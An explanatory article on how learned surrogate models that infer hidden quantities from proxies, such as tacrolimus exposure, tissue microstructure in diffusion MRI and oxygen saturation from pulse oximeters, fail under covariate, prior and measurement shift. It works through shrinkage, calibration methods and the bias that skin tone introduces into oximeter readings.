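# Inferring hidden quantities from proxies: how learned models fail under distribution shift, and what that means for dosing

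## What does it mean to infer a hidden quantity from a proxy?

Doctors and engineers often need a value that nobody can measure when they have to decide. They estimate this hidden quantity from a proxy, a signal that is easier to obtain and varies with it. A learned surrogate is a model, fitted to data or simulations, that converts the proxy into an estimate. How well it works depends on how closely the cases it is used on resemble the cases it was fitted to.

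One example comes from tacrolimus, the main drug for preventing rejection after a kidney transplant. Too little in the blood can lead to rejection, and too much can cause infection or kidney damage. People eliminate the drug at very different rates, so the same dose produces very different exposure across patients. Clinicians express exposure as the AUC, the area under the curve of blood concentration over one dosing interval.

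To obtain the AUC directly, a nurse draws around ten blood samples over 12 or 24 hours. The trapezoidal rule then joins the concentrations with straight lines and adds up the area beneath them:

AUC = Σ ½ (Cᵢ + Cᵢ₊₁)(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the concentration at time tᵢ. Few outpatient clinics could do this for every patient. In routine practice, as Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discordance between trough concentration and tacrolimus exposure*, describe it, physicians rely on the trough, a single concentration just before the morning dose. A more informative method takes two or three samples and estimates the AUC from them. In the trial behind *Tacrolimus Exposure Before and After a Switch*, patients on the twice-daily form gave samples before the dose and one and three hours after it. Study nurses collected the morning samples as drops of blood on paper cards and taught the patients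 to take later ones themselves at home. The cards went by post to a hospital laboratory in Limoges. The laboratory sent the clinician an estimated AUC and a recommended dose within a day of receiving the cards, or five days at most.

The hidden quantity here is the AUC, and the proxies are the two or three concentrations. The reference measurement, which is treated as the truth when someone trains or checks the surrogate, is the AUC from the full profile, but it has errors of its own. Maurel, Guilloux and colleagues (2026), in *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing*, compared estimates with full profiles at 91 pairs of clinic visits. In 72 of the pairs, a profile stopped short of 12 hours, and they filled the gap by assuming that the concentration had returned to its value before the dose. Such choices can affect the AUC. When Kwon and colleagues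 instead extended the last measured segment in a straight line, the AUC a week after surgery was 9% lower.

### Three ways to build the surrogate

The plainest method is regression on paired reference measurements. Researchers collect full profiles from a group of patients, which gives them both the AUC and the few samples a clinic would have taken, and they fit an equation from one to the other. Minamisono, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *Establishment of accurate estimation equations for area under the concentration curves*, did this with 90 nine-sample profiles from Japanese kidney recipients, using 48 to fit the equations and 42 to check the best of them. One of their fitted equations for once-daily tacrolimus is

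AUC = 2.13 + 19.39 C₀ + 1.91 C₁ + 5.01 C₃

with concentrations in nanograms per millilitre before the dose and one and three hours after it. Concentrations of 5.5, 10 and 12 give an AUC of 188 ng·h/mL, close to the average in that group. Nothing in the equation describes how the body absorbs or eliminates the drug. The weight of 19.39 on the trough is simply the number that fitted these patients, on this formulation, at these sampling times.

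Machine-learning methods replace the straight-line equation with a more flexible one, but they still need references to learn from. In *Application of machine learning to predict tacrolimus exposure*, Ponthier, Marquet and colleagues (2022) asked whether a small set of accurate references would work better than a large set of rough ones. They used 13-sample profiles from 210 liver and kidney recipients. The models in *Tacrolimus exposure prediction using machine learning* had learned from more than 6,000 AUCs from a dosing service, each itself estimated from about three samples. The accurate references gave no visible improvement, although Ponthier and colleagues caution that the comparison is indirect because the formulations differed.

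Where real profiles are scarce, researchers can train a network, or any other flexible model, on simulated patients. They take a published set of equations for the drug and draw a clearance (the volume of blood freed of drug per unit of time), a volume of distribution and an absorption rate for each simulated patient. Solving the equations gives the whole concentration curve, including the exact AUC and the concentrations at the usual sampling times. *Estimation of drug exposure by machine learning based on simulations* trained and tested boosted decision trees on 9,000 such profiles, with a concentration every half hour. Maurel and colleagues used neural networks. The advantage of simulation is that the true exposure is available for every patient at any dose, including doses the patient never took. The drawback is that the network learns only from simulated patients, so if the equations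 leave out something that happens in real ones, the network can't learn it from more simulated data.

The oldest method in dosing software, the population pharmacokinetic model, uses those equations directly to describe how a drug moves through the body. It combines typical values for parameters such as clearance with a measure of how much individuals vary around those values and adjustments for characteristics such as body weight. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Global research on the utilization of population pharmacokinetic model* that researchers can build such a model with only one or a few samples per participant, while older methods typically needed six or more.

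Bayesian estimation then fits the model to one patient. Suppose, to keep it simple, that only clearance varies. Write the patient's clearance as the typical value multiplied by e^η, where η is zero for the typical patient and varies between patients with variance ω². The software looks for the η that minimises

Σ (yⱼ − f(tⱼ, η))² / σ² + η² / ω²

Here yⱼ is the concentration measured at time tⱼ, f is the concentration the model predicts, and σ² is the variance of the measurement error. The sum penalises a poor fit to the patient's own samples, and the final term penalises distance from the typical patient. With few or noisy samples, the final term dominates and pulls the estimate towards the population average, an effect called shrinkage.

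The software can then calculate exposure from the clearance. At steady state, if the body eliminates the drug in proportion to its concentration, the AUC equals the dose divided by the apparent clearance (clearance divided by the fraction of the dose that reaches the blood). For example, a dose of 4 mg and an apparent clearance of 30 litres an hour give an AUC of 133 ng·h/mL. The same division can predict the AUC for a dose the patient has not yet received, which the regression equation cannot do, though the accuracy of that prediction depends on the software's equations.

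In practice, these methods can depend on one another. A network trained on simulations depends on the population model that generated them, and a regression can also depend on one if its reference values are Bayesian estimates. The reference values in a test set can too. For one of their two external groups, 48 liver recipients, Ponthier and colleagues took the reference AUC from a population model applied to nine samples. Agreement with such a reference is partly agreement with another model, so it is weaker evidence than agreement with a measured curve.

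Process engineers have long done the same thing with soft sensors, also called virtual sensors, which are programs that combine several measurements to calculate a quantity no instrument in the plant reads directly. Many soft sensors use a Kalman filter, which weighs a model's prediction against each new noisy measurement, much as Bayesian dosing software weighs what is typical of patients against one patient's blood samples.

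Drug trials use the word surrogate differently. A surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, stands in for a future outcome, such as survival. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha, 2026) notes that the usual justification is causal, meaning that the treatment has to affect the final outcome through the surrogate. By contrast, a tacrolimus AUC already exists while the nurse is drawing the samples, so clinicians could check the estimate against a fuller set of samples the same day.

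### Measuring the error

For each patient the relative error is the estimate divided by the reference, minus one. An estimate of 120 against a reference of 100 has an error of +20%. Maurel and colleagues summarise these errors in three ways, which suit most dosing studies:

- Bias is the median of the signed errors. It shows whether the surrogate runs high or low overall.
- The median absolute percentage error ignores the sign and gives the size of a typical miss.
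- The share within 20% is the proportion of patients whose estimate falls between 80% and 120% of the reference, the range that specialists accept for tacrolimus.

Suppose five patients have errors of −30%, −10%, −5%, +5% and +15%. The bias is −5%, the median absolute error is 10%, and four of the five estimates, or 80%, fall within the accepted range. All three figures are needed because a surrogate that is 40% too high for half its patients and 40% too low for the rest could show almost no bias while getting every patient's exposure wrong.

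Some studies report means instead, usually the mean percentage error for bias and the root-mean-square error for precision. Squaring gives large errors much more weight. In one evaluation by Maurel and colleagues, one patient out of 1,000 accounted for 78% of the total squared error. Medians avoid this problem, but they don't show that such a patient exists, and that patient may be the one the dose harms. It therefore helps to also report the number of very large errors, as Maurel and colleagues do by counting those above 100%.

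### Three kinds of distribution shift

An error figure belongs to the patients who produced it. To describe what happens with other patients, write H for the hidden quantity and X for the proxy, where X includes everything the surrogate receives as input. Four distributions matter. p(X) is the mix of proxy values in a group, and p(H) is the mix of hidden values. p(X|H) describes the proxies that a given hidden value produces, and p(H|X) describes the hidden values that lie behind a given proxy reading. A surrogate approximates p(H|X), or some summary of it such as the average. Bayes' rule connects the four:

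p(H|X) = p(X|H) p(H) / p(X)

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the cases the model is used on. We distinguish three kinds because they leave different parts of this equation unchanged.

| Shift | p(X) | p(H) | p(X given H) | p(H given X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | changes | usually changes | usually changes | same |
| Prior shift | usually changes | changes | same | changes |
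| Measurement shift | usually changes | same | changes | usually changes |

The gene CYP3A5 can illustrate both covariate and prior shift, with tacrolimus clearance as H. It codes for an enzyme that breaks down tacrolimus, and carriers of the variant CYP3A5\*1 clear the drug faster. *Evaluation of Different Initial Doses of Envarsus* cites a predominantly white cohort of 425 patients in which 19.3% carried at least one copy, and notes that Black recipients may need up to twice the dose of white recipients to reach a similar trough.

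Covariate shift occurs, for example, when a hospital with more carriers adopts a surrogate that takes genotype as an input. The mix of genotypes differs, but a given genotype with given concentrations still implies the same clearance.

In an example of prior shift, the same hospital adopts a surrogate without the genotype. Its patients clear the drug faster on average, but a given clearance still produces the same concentrations at a given dose.

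So the kind of shift depends on the model's inputs as well as on the patients.

Measurement shift: on the day of transplant surgery, a given tacrolimus trough goes with about 18% more exposure than it does a week later.

That last figure comes from Kwon and colleagues, who followed 80 kidney recipients. Overall exposure was also higher on the day of surgery, so p(H) changed too and this is not a pure example of measurement shift. But the shape of the curve also changed. The median peak on the day of surgery was about one and a half times as high as a week later, while the median trough was only slightly higher. That is hard to explain unless the relationship between exposure and trough had changed. A pulse oximeter that reads differently through darker skin is another example of measurement shift.

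Prior shift is the case most likely to confuse, because the surrogate can go wrong even when the biology and the assay are identical in both places. Suppose that, at a standard starting dose, 80% of fast eliminators and 20% of slow eliminators have a low trough. Where one patient in five is a fast eliminator, half of the low troughs come from fast eliminators (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, against 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 from slow ones). In a hospital where three in five are fast eliminators, 86% do (0.48 against 0.08). The same laboratory result is now stronger evidence of fast elimination because more of the patients are fast eliminators. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), which also uses the names label shift and prevalence shift, gives the familiar example of a pandemic, when a patient with the same symptoms is more likely to have the disease.

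The name for measurement shift is less settled. Many authors would call it concept shift, which *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines as a change in p(H|X) while p(X) stays the same. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* bases the definition on the direction of causation. When the hidden quantity produces the signal, as exposure produces concentrations, concept shift is a change in p(X|H) while p(H) stays the same, which is measurement shift as defined here. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relationship between X and H. Handling it requires further learning, possibly from new labelled examples, which in dosing means new reference measurements.

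Covariate shift leaves p(H|X) unchanged, but it can still be harmful. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states formally that training data do not define p(H|X) for proxy values that never occur in them. If a surrogate learned only from adults receives a small child's weight, it will return a number, but nothing supports the claim that the old relationship still holds.

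The shifts also differ in what a hospital can observe. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) stresses that covariate and prior shift are not symmetric, because the analyst knows the new distribution of the proxies under covariate shift but not the new distribution of the hidden quantity under prior shift. A hospital has proxies on file for all its patients but full profiles for very few. It can see that its troughs are lower than those in the training data, but any of the three shifts could have caused this, and the old p(H|X) still applies only under covariate shift.

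## Why does the estimate depend on who was in the training data?

A single proxy reading rarely determines the hidden quantity, because patients with quite different clearances can have the same reading. The surrogate has to return one number for all of them. Most developers choose that number by training the model to minimize the mean squared error, which is the average of (estimate − reference)².

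Take all the training patients with the same reading x, and let c be the number the surrogate returns for them. Their average squared error is

E[(H − c)² | X = x] = Var(H | X = x) + (E[H | X = x] − c)²

The first term is the spread among those patients, which no choice of c can change. The second is zero when c equals their average. So a flexible enough model with enough data ends up returning E[H|X], the mean of the hidden quantity given the proxy. By Bayes' rule, that mean is

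E[H | X = x] = ∫ h p(x|h) p(h) dh / ∫ p(x|h) p(h) dh

Here p(h) is the mix of hidden values in the training data, so two hospitals with the same assay would train different surrogates if one saw a higher proportion of fast eliminators.

The effect has a simple formula when H follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance ω², and the proxy is H plus independent normal noise with variance σ². Given a reading x, the probability of a hidden value h is then proportional to

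exp{ −½ [ (x − h)²/σ² + (h − m)²/ω² ] }

This is a normal curve in h, so its mean lies at its peak, where the derivative of the bracket is zero: (h − x)/σ² + (h − m)/ω² = 0. Solving for h gives

estimate = m + k(x − m), with k = ω² / (ω² + σ²)

If the proxy has no noise, k is 1 and the estimate equals the reading. As the noise grows, k falls towards 0 and the estimate moves towards the training average, whatever the reading. Bayesian dosing software shrinks estimates in the same way, and the bracket contains the same two penalties. In the software, a developer specifies the penalty for departing from the typical patient, whereas a network trained on squared error learns it from its training patients without anyone having to choose it.

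### A worked example

A hypothetical drug is given intravenously, so the whole dose reaches the blood. In the training population, clearance averages 5 L/h with a standard deviation of 1 L/h, and the proxy is clearance plus noise with the same standard deviation. Then k = 0.5, and the surrogate moves every reading halfway towards 5 L/h.

Now a hospital adopts it for a group whose clearance averages 8 L/h. The proxy works as before, so this is prior shift. The readings correctly average 8 L/h, but the estimates average 5 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 6.5 L/h.

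Suppose the target exposure is 500 mg·h/L a day. The daily dose needed is the target multiplied by clearance, so a patient with a clearance of 8 needs 4,000 mg. If that patient's proxy also reads 8, the surrogate estimates a clearance of 6.5, so the patient gets 3,250 mg. The exposure is then 3,250 / 8 = 406 mg·h/L, or 19% below target.

The estimate of 6.5 was reasonable for the patients the surrogate was trained on. Only about one in 740 of them had a clearance of 8 or more, so when a patient had a reading of 8, noise had usually raised it above their true clearance. In the new hospital, though, a clearance of 8 is ordinary.

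Shrinkage can do more harm to patients who clear the drug slowly. A patient with a clearance of 2 L/h and a reading of 2 gets an estimate of 3.5 and a dose of 1,750 mg, which produces an exposure of 875, 75% above target. Both estimates are off by 1.5 L/h, but exposure is dose divided by clearance, so the same error changes exposure more when clearance is low.

### More patients, or more readings per patient

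More training data from the old group would not help, because k depends on the two variances, not on the number of patients. A straight line fitted to 100 patients from that group would have a slope of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05, and with 10,000 patients the standard error would be 0.005. The larger training set would only make it more certain that the new group's average estimate will be 6.5.

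A more flexible model does not help either. Astronomers meet the same problem when they infer the composition of stars from noisy spectra. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2025) tested whether neural networks avoid it. The networks had over 4,000 parameters and learned from 1,000 examples in which the output was twice the true input, with noise added to the inputs. When the noise was as large as the spread of the true inputs, the predictions covered about half the true range, as k = 0.5 implies. When the noise was a third as large as the spread, they covered about 90%. Ordinary straight-line regression did the same. Changing the strength of regularisation, a common remedy for overfitting, made no difference. The earlier paper, *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* (2024), found that when the noise exceeded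 the spread, the shrinkage for curved relationships was even stronger than a simple formula predicts.

Better reference values don't remove shrinkage either. Ting points out that random errors in the references add scatter to the predictions without pulling them towards the average. Bayesian reference values, however, are already biased towards the average of the population model behind them, and a surrogate trained on them learns that bias.

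More information about the individual patient does help. The average of four independent readings has a quarter of the noise variance, so a surrogate trained on such averages would have k = 0.8, and its estimates in the new hospital would average 7.4. The clinic has to average the readings before it estimates. If it ran the original surrogate on each reading and averaged the four results, its estimates would still average 6.5, because averaging the results reduces their noise but not their bias.

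### Inverse regression or classical calibration

Everything so far follows from predicting H from X, which statisticians call inverse regression. The alternative is classical calibration. Here the analyst models the proxy as a function of the hidden quantity, X = a + bH + noise, and then inverts the fitted line:

estimate = (x − a) / b

For example, an engineer sets a control surface to known angles, records the electrical signal at each one, and later converts signals back into angles. The names of the methods vary across the literature. In *The Prediction Properties of Inverse and Reverse Regression*, Parker, Vining and colleagues use "inverse" for the classical method and "reverse" for predicting H from X.

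In the clearance example, a = 0 and b = 1, so the classical estimate is the reading itself. In the new hospital, the estimates average 8 L/h, which is correct. However, classical estimates have higher variance than the shrunken estimates because they keep all the noise of the proxy. In the old population, their typical error is 1 L/h, compared with 0.71 L/h for the shrunken estimates. If the proxy responded only weakly to clearance, with b = 0.25, the inversion would multiply the noise by four.

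The choice between classical calibration and inverse regression also depends on which shift the analyst expects. Classical calibration relies on p(X|H), so it remains valid under prior shift, while inverse regression relies on p(H|X) and remains valid under covariate shift.

Statisticians have argued about the two methods for decades. *A Dynamic Approach to Linear Statistical Calibration* (2014) traces the classical method to Eisenhart in 1939 and inverse regression to Krutchkoff in 1967. Krutchkoff found in simulations that inverse regression always had the smaller mean squared error. Part of the reason is that the classical method divides by the fitted slope b, which can by chance be close to zero and give an enormous estimate. *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* (2017) gives the formal result that the classical estimator has infinite mean squared error,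 while the inverse regression estimator has finite mean squared error.

Parker and colleagues think the oddity matters little, because a precise instrument almost never produces a slope near zero. They also cite Berkson and Halperin, who showed that in large samples, inverse regression has the smaller squared error only when the true value is close to the average of the calibration data.

In their own simulations, they calibrated an instrument on six standards, two each at −1, 0 and 1. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the two methods gave nearly identical 95% intervals and negligible bias. With 0.5, the classical estimates at the ends of the range were on average about 0.13 too far from the centre, and the inverse-regression estimates about 0.17 too close to it. But the classical intervals at those points were about 6.5 wide, more than three times the range of the standards, compared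 with 2.9 for inverse regression. The choice of method therefore hardly matters for a good laboratory instrument, but it matters a great deal for a proxy as noisy as the one in the clearance example.

*A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* reproduces a theorem by Hoadley. It shows that, for a single new reading, the inverse-regression estimate is exactly the Bayesian estimate under a particular bell-shaped prior centred on the average of the calibration data. An analyst who regresses H on X has therefore adopted something like that prior, knowingly or not.

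The same problem arises when climate researchers infer past conditions from tree rings, using a model fitted to the years that have instrument records. *A Model-Based Approach to Climate Reconstruction Using Tree-Ring Data* (2015) shows that inverse regression pulls the reconstructed values towards the average of those years and has the smaller squared error only for periods close to that average. Unusually warm or cold periods, which may be of most interest, come out too mild. For low-cost air-pollution sensors, *A dynamic spatial filtering approach to mitigate underestimation bias* (2022) proves that inverse regression gives estimates that are too low when pollution is high. Modelling the sensor reading from the true concentration and then inverting the model removes this bias in large samples. *Error Asymmetry in Causal and Anticausal Regression* (2016) makes the more general point that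 predicting a cause directly from its effect gives more bias than inverting a model of how the cause produces the effect.

Rescaling the shrunken results is another option, but the right factor depends on the population too. In a similar method called regression calibration, epidemiologists estimate an effect from an error-prone measure of exposure, then correct it with a factor from a separate validation study that also measured exposure accurately. Suppose the validation study has k = 0.5, as in the clearance example, but true values in the main study have a standard deviation of 2, so k there is 0.8. Dividing by 0.5 would turn an estimate 20% too small into one 60% too large. *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction* (2026) shows when this happens and finds cases in which the correction leaves more bias than no correction.

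Ting's method for removing shrinkage from neural networks, LatentNN, treats the true inputs as extra unknowns and fits them together with the network's weights, penalizing values far from the observed readings. With one input, it restored the full range of predictions even when the noise was as large as the spread. With three related inputs at that noise level, it restored about 70% of the range, while a standard network kept about 20%. The user must supply the noise levels, and the method works best when the noise is less than about half the spread. Ting judges the method by the range of its predictions, but a full range doesn't guarantee small errors. A network that applies the right relationship to a noisy reading still carries the noise into its prediction, as classical calibration does.

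### Healthy brains as training data

*Training data distribution significantly impacts the estimation of tissue microstructure* (Gyori, Palombo and colleagues, 2021) directly measured the effect of the training distribution in diffusion MRI, which records how water moves through tissue. Researchers use the signal to infer features too small for the scanner to show, such as the share of the tissue made up of nerve fibres, which are modelled as thin cylinders.

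Their simpler model had two unknowns, the cylinder share and how freely water diffuses along the cylinders. The team simulated signals for 524,288 combinations of the two and used three quarters for training. They trained one network on combinations spread evenly over the whole plausible range, and another on combinations drawn in the proportions found in the brains of five healthy volunteers. They tested both networks on 441 combinations spread evenly over the range, with 10,000 noisy signals for each. They also compared the networks with conventional fitting, which searches for the best match to each signal separately and needs no training set.

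The results below are for the cylinder share, which runs from 0 to 1, at about the noise level of the real scans.

| Method | Mean bias | Mean standard deviation | Mean root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional fitting | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.088 |
| Network, even training | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.064 |
| Network, healthy-brain training | 0.102 | 0.032 | 0.119 |

The network trained on healthy brains gave the most consistent but least accurate estimates. Someone who scanned the same unusual tissue several times might well mistake the close agreement between the results for accuracy. The test somewhat favours even training, because it weighted rare and common tissue equally. A network trained on a half-and-half mixture did almost as well as the evenly trained one, with a bias of 0.037.

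Gyori and colleagues mapped the bias across the range and found what they call sinks, points towards which the estimates for tissue with similar values are biased. In the healthy-brain network, one sink lay near the most common training combination, and the bias towards it grew with the noise, much as the formula for k would suggest. But this network had sinks even without noise, when k would be 1, so noise is not the only cause. Another may be a poor fit where training examples were scarce.

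They also placed a small abnormality in the white matter of a simulated brain. Its values were slightly below the volunteers' average and resembled those of normal white matter in older people. Every method showed the abnormality at the ordinary noise level, but none did at five times that level. At the higher level, conventional fitting produced a visibly grainy map, so a radiologist would know not to trust it, but the networks produced smooth maps in which the abnormal area's values had shifted towards those of healthy tissue. Random forests, another common kind of machine-learning model, behaved similarly to the networks.

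Training on evenly spread values did not remove the problem, because an even spread is also a prior. At high noise, the network trained this way still overestimated diffusion in this abnormality. Widening the training distribution raises k, but k stays below 1. If the clearance surrogate had learned from patients with the same average but a standard deviation of 3, k would be 0.9 and the estimates in the new hospital would average 7.7. Its estimates for patients like the original ones would be noisier than before.

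More recent software lets researchers change the distributions that generate the training data, as with the package Gong and Yendiki describe in *Microstructure.jl* (2026). *Realistic noise synthesis reduces bias and improves tissue microstructure estimation* (2026) extends the concern from tissue to noise. Developers commonly simulate noise of uniform strength, although its strength varies in real scans, and a network trained on the wrong noise can learn the wrong relationship.

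### Several hidden states behind one signal

In the clearance example, noise makes a reading ambiguous. A reading can also be ambiguous with a perfect instrument, when different hidden states produce the same signal. MRI researchers call this degeneracy. Guerreri, Epstein and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving quantitative MRI model degeneracy with machine learning*, proved that if n training examples share one signal, a flexible enough network trained on squared error returns the plain average of their n hidden values.

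That average may not describe any real tissue. Dosing has a similar problem, since a low drug concentration can mean fast elimination or a missed dose. If the training data contain both kinds of patient, the estimated clearance falls between the values for the two groups. If every simulated patient took every dose, the network will estimate fast elimination from the low concentration, and a clinician who relied on that estimate would raise the dose of someone who had only forgotten a tablet.

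Guerreri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. The first hides real differences between people, and no choice of training data can resolve it. In the second, only one of the candidate states ever occurs, so they propose removing the others from the training data. They tried this on the white matter of one healthy person. Conventional fitting to a standard scan gave two clusters of possible tissue properties. A richer scan, which added a second way of encoding water movement, gave estimates that overlapped with only one cluster.

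They then trained two networks for the standard scan, one on both clusters and one on only the cluster that the richer scan supported. For the density of nerve fibres, the root-mean-square error was 0.23 with conventional fitting, 0.12 with both clusters and 0.06 with one cluster. Errors in the other three properties also fell when they removed the second cluster. All of this comes from a single healthy brain, though. If disease produced tissue in the discarded cluster, the one-cluster network would give it healthy values, because its training data contained no others.

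### Training with a penalty on bias

When the training patients are simulated, the developer has to choose p(H). *Learning to Estimate Without Bias* (Diskin, Eldar and Wiesel, 2021) calls this choice a fictitious prior. The developer may have intended it only to generate examples, but it influences every estimate.

Their remedy changes what the network minimises. For each simulated hidden value hᵢ, the developer generates M proxies xᵢⱼ, as if measuring the same patient M times. With ĥ for the network's estimate, training minimises

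mean over i of (ĥ(xᵢ) − hᵢ)² + λ × mean over i of [ (mean over j of ĥ(xᵢⱼ)) − hᵢ ]²

The first term is ordinary squared error. The second is large when the errors for a given hidden value fail to average out, and λ sets how much that counts. In the linear case, the penalty divides the influence of the prior by λ + 1. For the clearance example this gives

k = ω² / (ω² + σ²/(λ + 1))

The table follows from that formula, with the new group again averaging 8 L/h with a standard deviation of 1.

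| λ | k | Average estimate, new group | Mean squared error, old group | Mean squared error, new group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 6.5 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 7.0 | 0.56 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 7.4 | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| very large | 1.00 | 8.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a small penalty (λ = 1), the error in the old group rises by about 10%, but the error in the new group falls by more than 40%. With a very large λ, the estimate is the same as in classical calibration.

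Diskin and colleagues found a similar trade-off with neural networks that estimated nine unknowns, each between 0 and 1. They trained the networks on values spread evenly over that range. The ordinary network had smaller errors than the penalised one when the test values came from the same distribution, but its accuracy fell sharply when the test values all lay between 0 and 0.4. The penalised network stayed close to the theoretical limit for unbiased estimators in both tests.

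The method needs many proxies for the same hidden value. A simulator can easily supply these, but a clinic with one blood profile per patient can't. The guarantee also holds only when each estimate rests on many observations and the errors are small. Diskin and colleagues say some bias is usually preferable otherwise. They add that for many problems a wide enough training distribution gives nearly the same result without a penalty.

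### When shrinkage is the right choice

If the population hasn't changed, shrinkage helps. In the old group, the shrunken estimates have half the mean squared error of the raw readings, and no other estimate from a single reading has a lower mean squared error.

The advantage also survives a modest shift. Suppose the new group has the same spread and the proxy the same noise, but average clearance has moved by Δ. The shrunken estimates still have a smaller mean squared error than the raw readings as long as

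Δ² < ω² + σ²

The prior helps only if the average has moved by less than one standard deviation of the readings in the training data. In the example that limit is about 1.4 L/h, and the new hospital's average has moved by 3 L/h. A noisier proxy raises the limit, so even a somewhat inaccurate prior is useful when the readings alone are not very informative.

This defence applies only to average error. Even in the unchanged population, shrinkage increases the expected squared error for patients whose clearance is more than about 1.7 standard deviations from the mean, roughly one in twelve. Repeating the estimate doesn't help them, because shrinkage shifts it in the same direction each time. Squared error also treats an underestimate and an overestimate of 1.5 L/h as equally bad, although in the example the underestimate left exposure 19% too low and the overestimate left it 75% too high.

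The defence also depends on the clinician knowing nothing relevant about the patient beyond the surrogate's inputs. Severe burns, for instance, can raise the clearance of some drugs. A surrogate without burns as an input may have the smallest possible average error across a hospital and still underdose patients in the burns unit. The staff there already know that their patients differ from the average patient, and the argument for shrinkage would hold again if the surrogate shrank its estimates towards the burns unit's own average.

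## What happens when the proxy stops tracking the hidden quantity as it did?

In the clearance example, the proxy worked equally well in both hospitals, and only the mix of patients differed. If instead the patients are the same but the new hospital's assay reads 1 L/h too high, the surrogate's estimates rise by 0.5 L/h, because it moves every reading halfway to the average (k = 0.5). Classical calibration, which worked well under prior shift, gives estimates that rise by the full 1 L/h. Using the average of four readings increases the surrogate's error to 0.8 L/h, because k rises to 0.8 and all four readings share the same bias.

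A change in how a proxy relates to the hidden quantity is called measurement shift. It affects pulse oximeters, blood tests of kidney function and monitors of anaesthetic depth, each for a different physical reason.

### Skin pigment and the pulse oximeter

A pulse oximeter estimates arterial oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. The reference measurement is made by analysing arterial blood in a laboratory instrument called a co-oximeter.

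A clip on the finger shines red light (about 660 nanometres) and infrared light (about 900) through the tissue. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs far more red light than haemoglobin with oxygen, while the two differ much less in the infrared. Each heartbeat pushes extra arterial blood into the finger, so slightly less light gets through. For each colour, the device divides this change, ΔT, by the average transmission, T̄, and then takes the ratio of the two results:

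R = (ΔT_red / T̄_red) / (ΔT_infrared / T̄_infrared)

The less oxygen the blood carries, the larger R is. A fitted line, or sometimes a quadratic curve, converts R to a saturation:

saturation = C₁ − C₂R

Manufacturers find C₁ and C₂ by experiment. Healthy volunteers breathe air with more and more nitrogen while staff take arterial blood samples through a catheter, and the manufacturer fits the line to the pairs of R and measured saturation. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* (Benner, Goel and Rea, 2026) reports that usually about 85% of the volunteers have light skin.

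Skin colour has some effect in practice, although in principle it should cancel out. If pigment lets through a fixed fraction of the light, it reduces ΔT and T̄ by the same factor, and dividing one by the other removes that factor.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested how skin tone affects readings from five fingertip models that the National Health Service in England had supplied to covid patients at home. Checking the readings requires arterial blood, so they studied 903 adults on ventilators in 24 intensive care units. Just before a routine arterial sample, staff clipped two of the models to fingers of the same hand. They also measured skin colour on the back of the hand with a spectrophotometer, whereas many earlier studies had relied on ethnicity or colour charts. The team deliberately recruited more patients with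 darker skin and collected 11,018 pairs of readings.

At any given arterial saturation, the five models read on average 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on a patient with the median dark skin tone than on one with the median light skin tone.

That matters because the home scheme told patients to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. Martin and colleagues counted how often each model read above 94% when arterial saturation was 92% or lower. Depending on the model, this happened in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. Within each model, the rate for dark skin was 2.3 to 7.1 times the rate for light skin. False alarms, however, became rarer as skin got darker. The choice of model also matters a lot, since the best model for dark skin missed fewer cases than the worst model for light skin.

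These rates may not apply exactly at home. Critically ill patients often have poor blood flow to the fingers, which can increase the effect of skin tone, and only 16% of the arterial samples were at 92% or below. Two earlier studies, each of about 400 patients, reached different conclusions about whether skin tone mattered, but both relied on subjective judgements of skin tone.

### How a one-point bias can double the missed cases

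A simple model shows why a small bias can have such a large effect. Suppose the readings are normally distributed around the true saturation H plus a bias b, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The chance that a reading exceeds 94% is

1 − Φ((94 − H − b) / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table gives the result for an unbiased oximeter and for one that reads a single point too high.

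| True saturation | Missed, no bias | Missed, 1 point too high | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 |
| 91% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 |
| 88% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.6 |

An unbiased oximeter misses a patient only when noise pushes the reading over the threshold, which is uncommon. If the oximeter reads one point too high, a smaller and much more common error is enough. This bias multiplies the miss rate most for the sickest patients, but most of the additional misses occur just below the threshold, where there are also more patients. In Martin and colleagues' samples, 14% of saturations were between 88% and 92%, and fewer than 2% were lower.

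The usual measure of oximeter accuracy is the root-mean-square error, √(bias² + standard deviation²). In this example it rises only from 2.0 to 2.2, while the missed cases roughly double or more. In the English data, it showed no consistent pattern across skin tones, partly because all five oximeter models read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones. The higher readings on dark skin therefore increased the error in patients short of oxygen but could reduce it in the others. The current international standard for oximeters relies on root-mean-square error alone, although US regulators have drafted additional criteria for skin tone.

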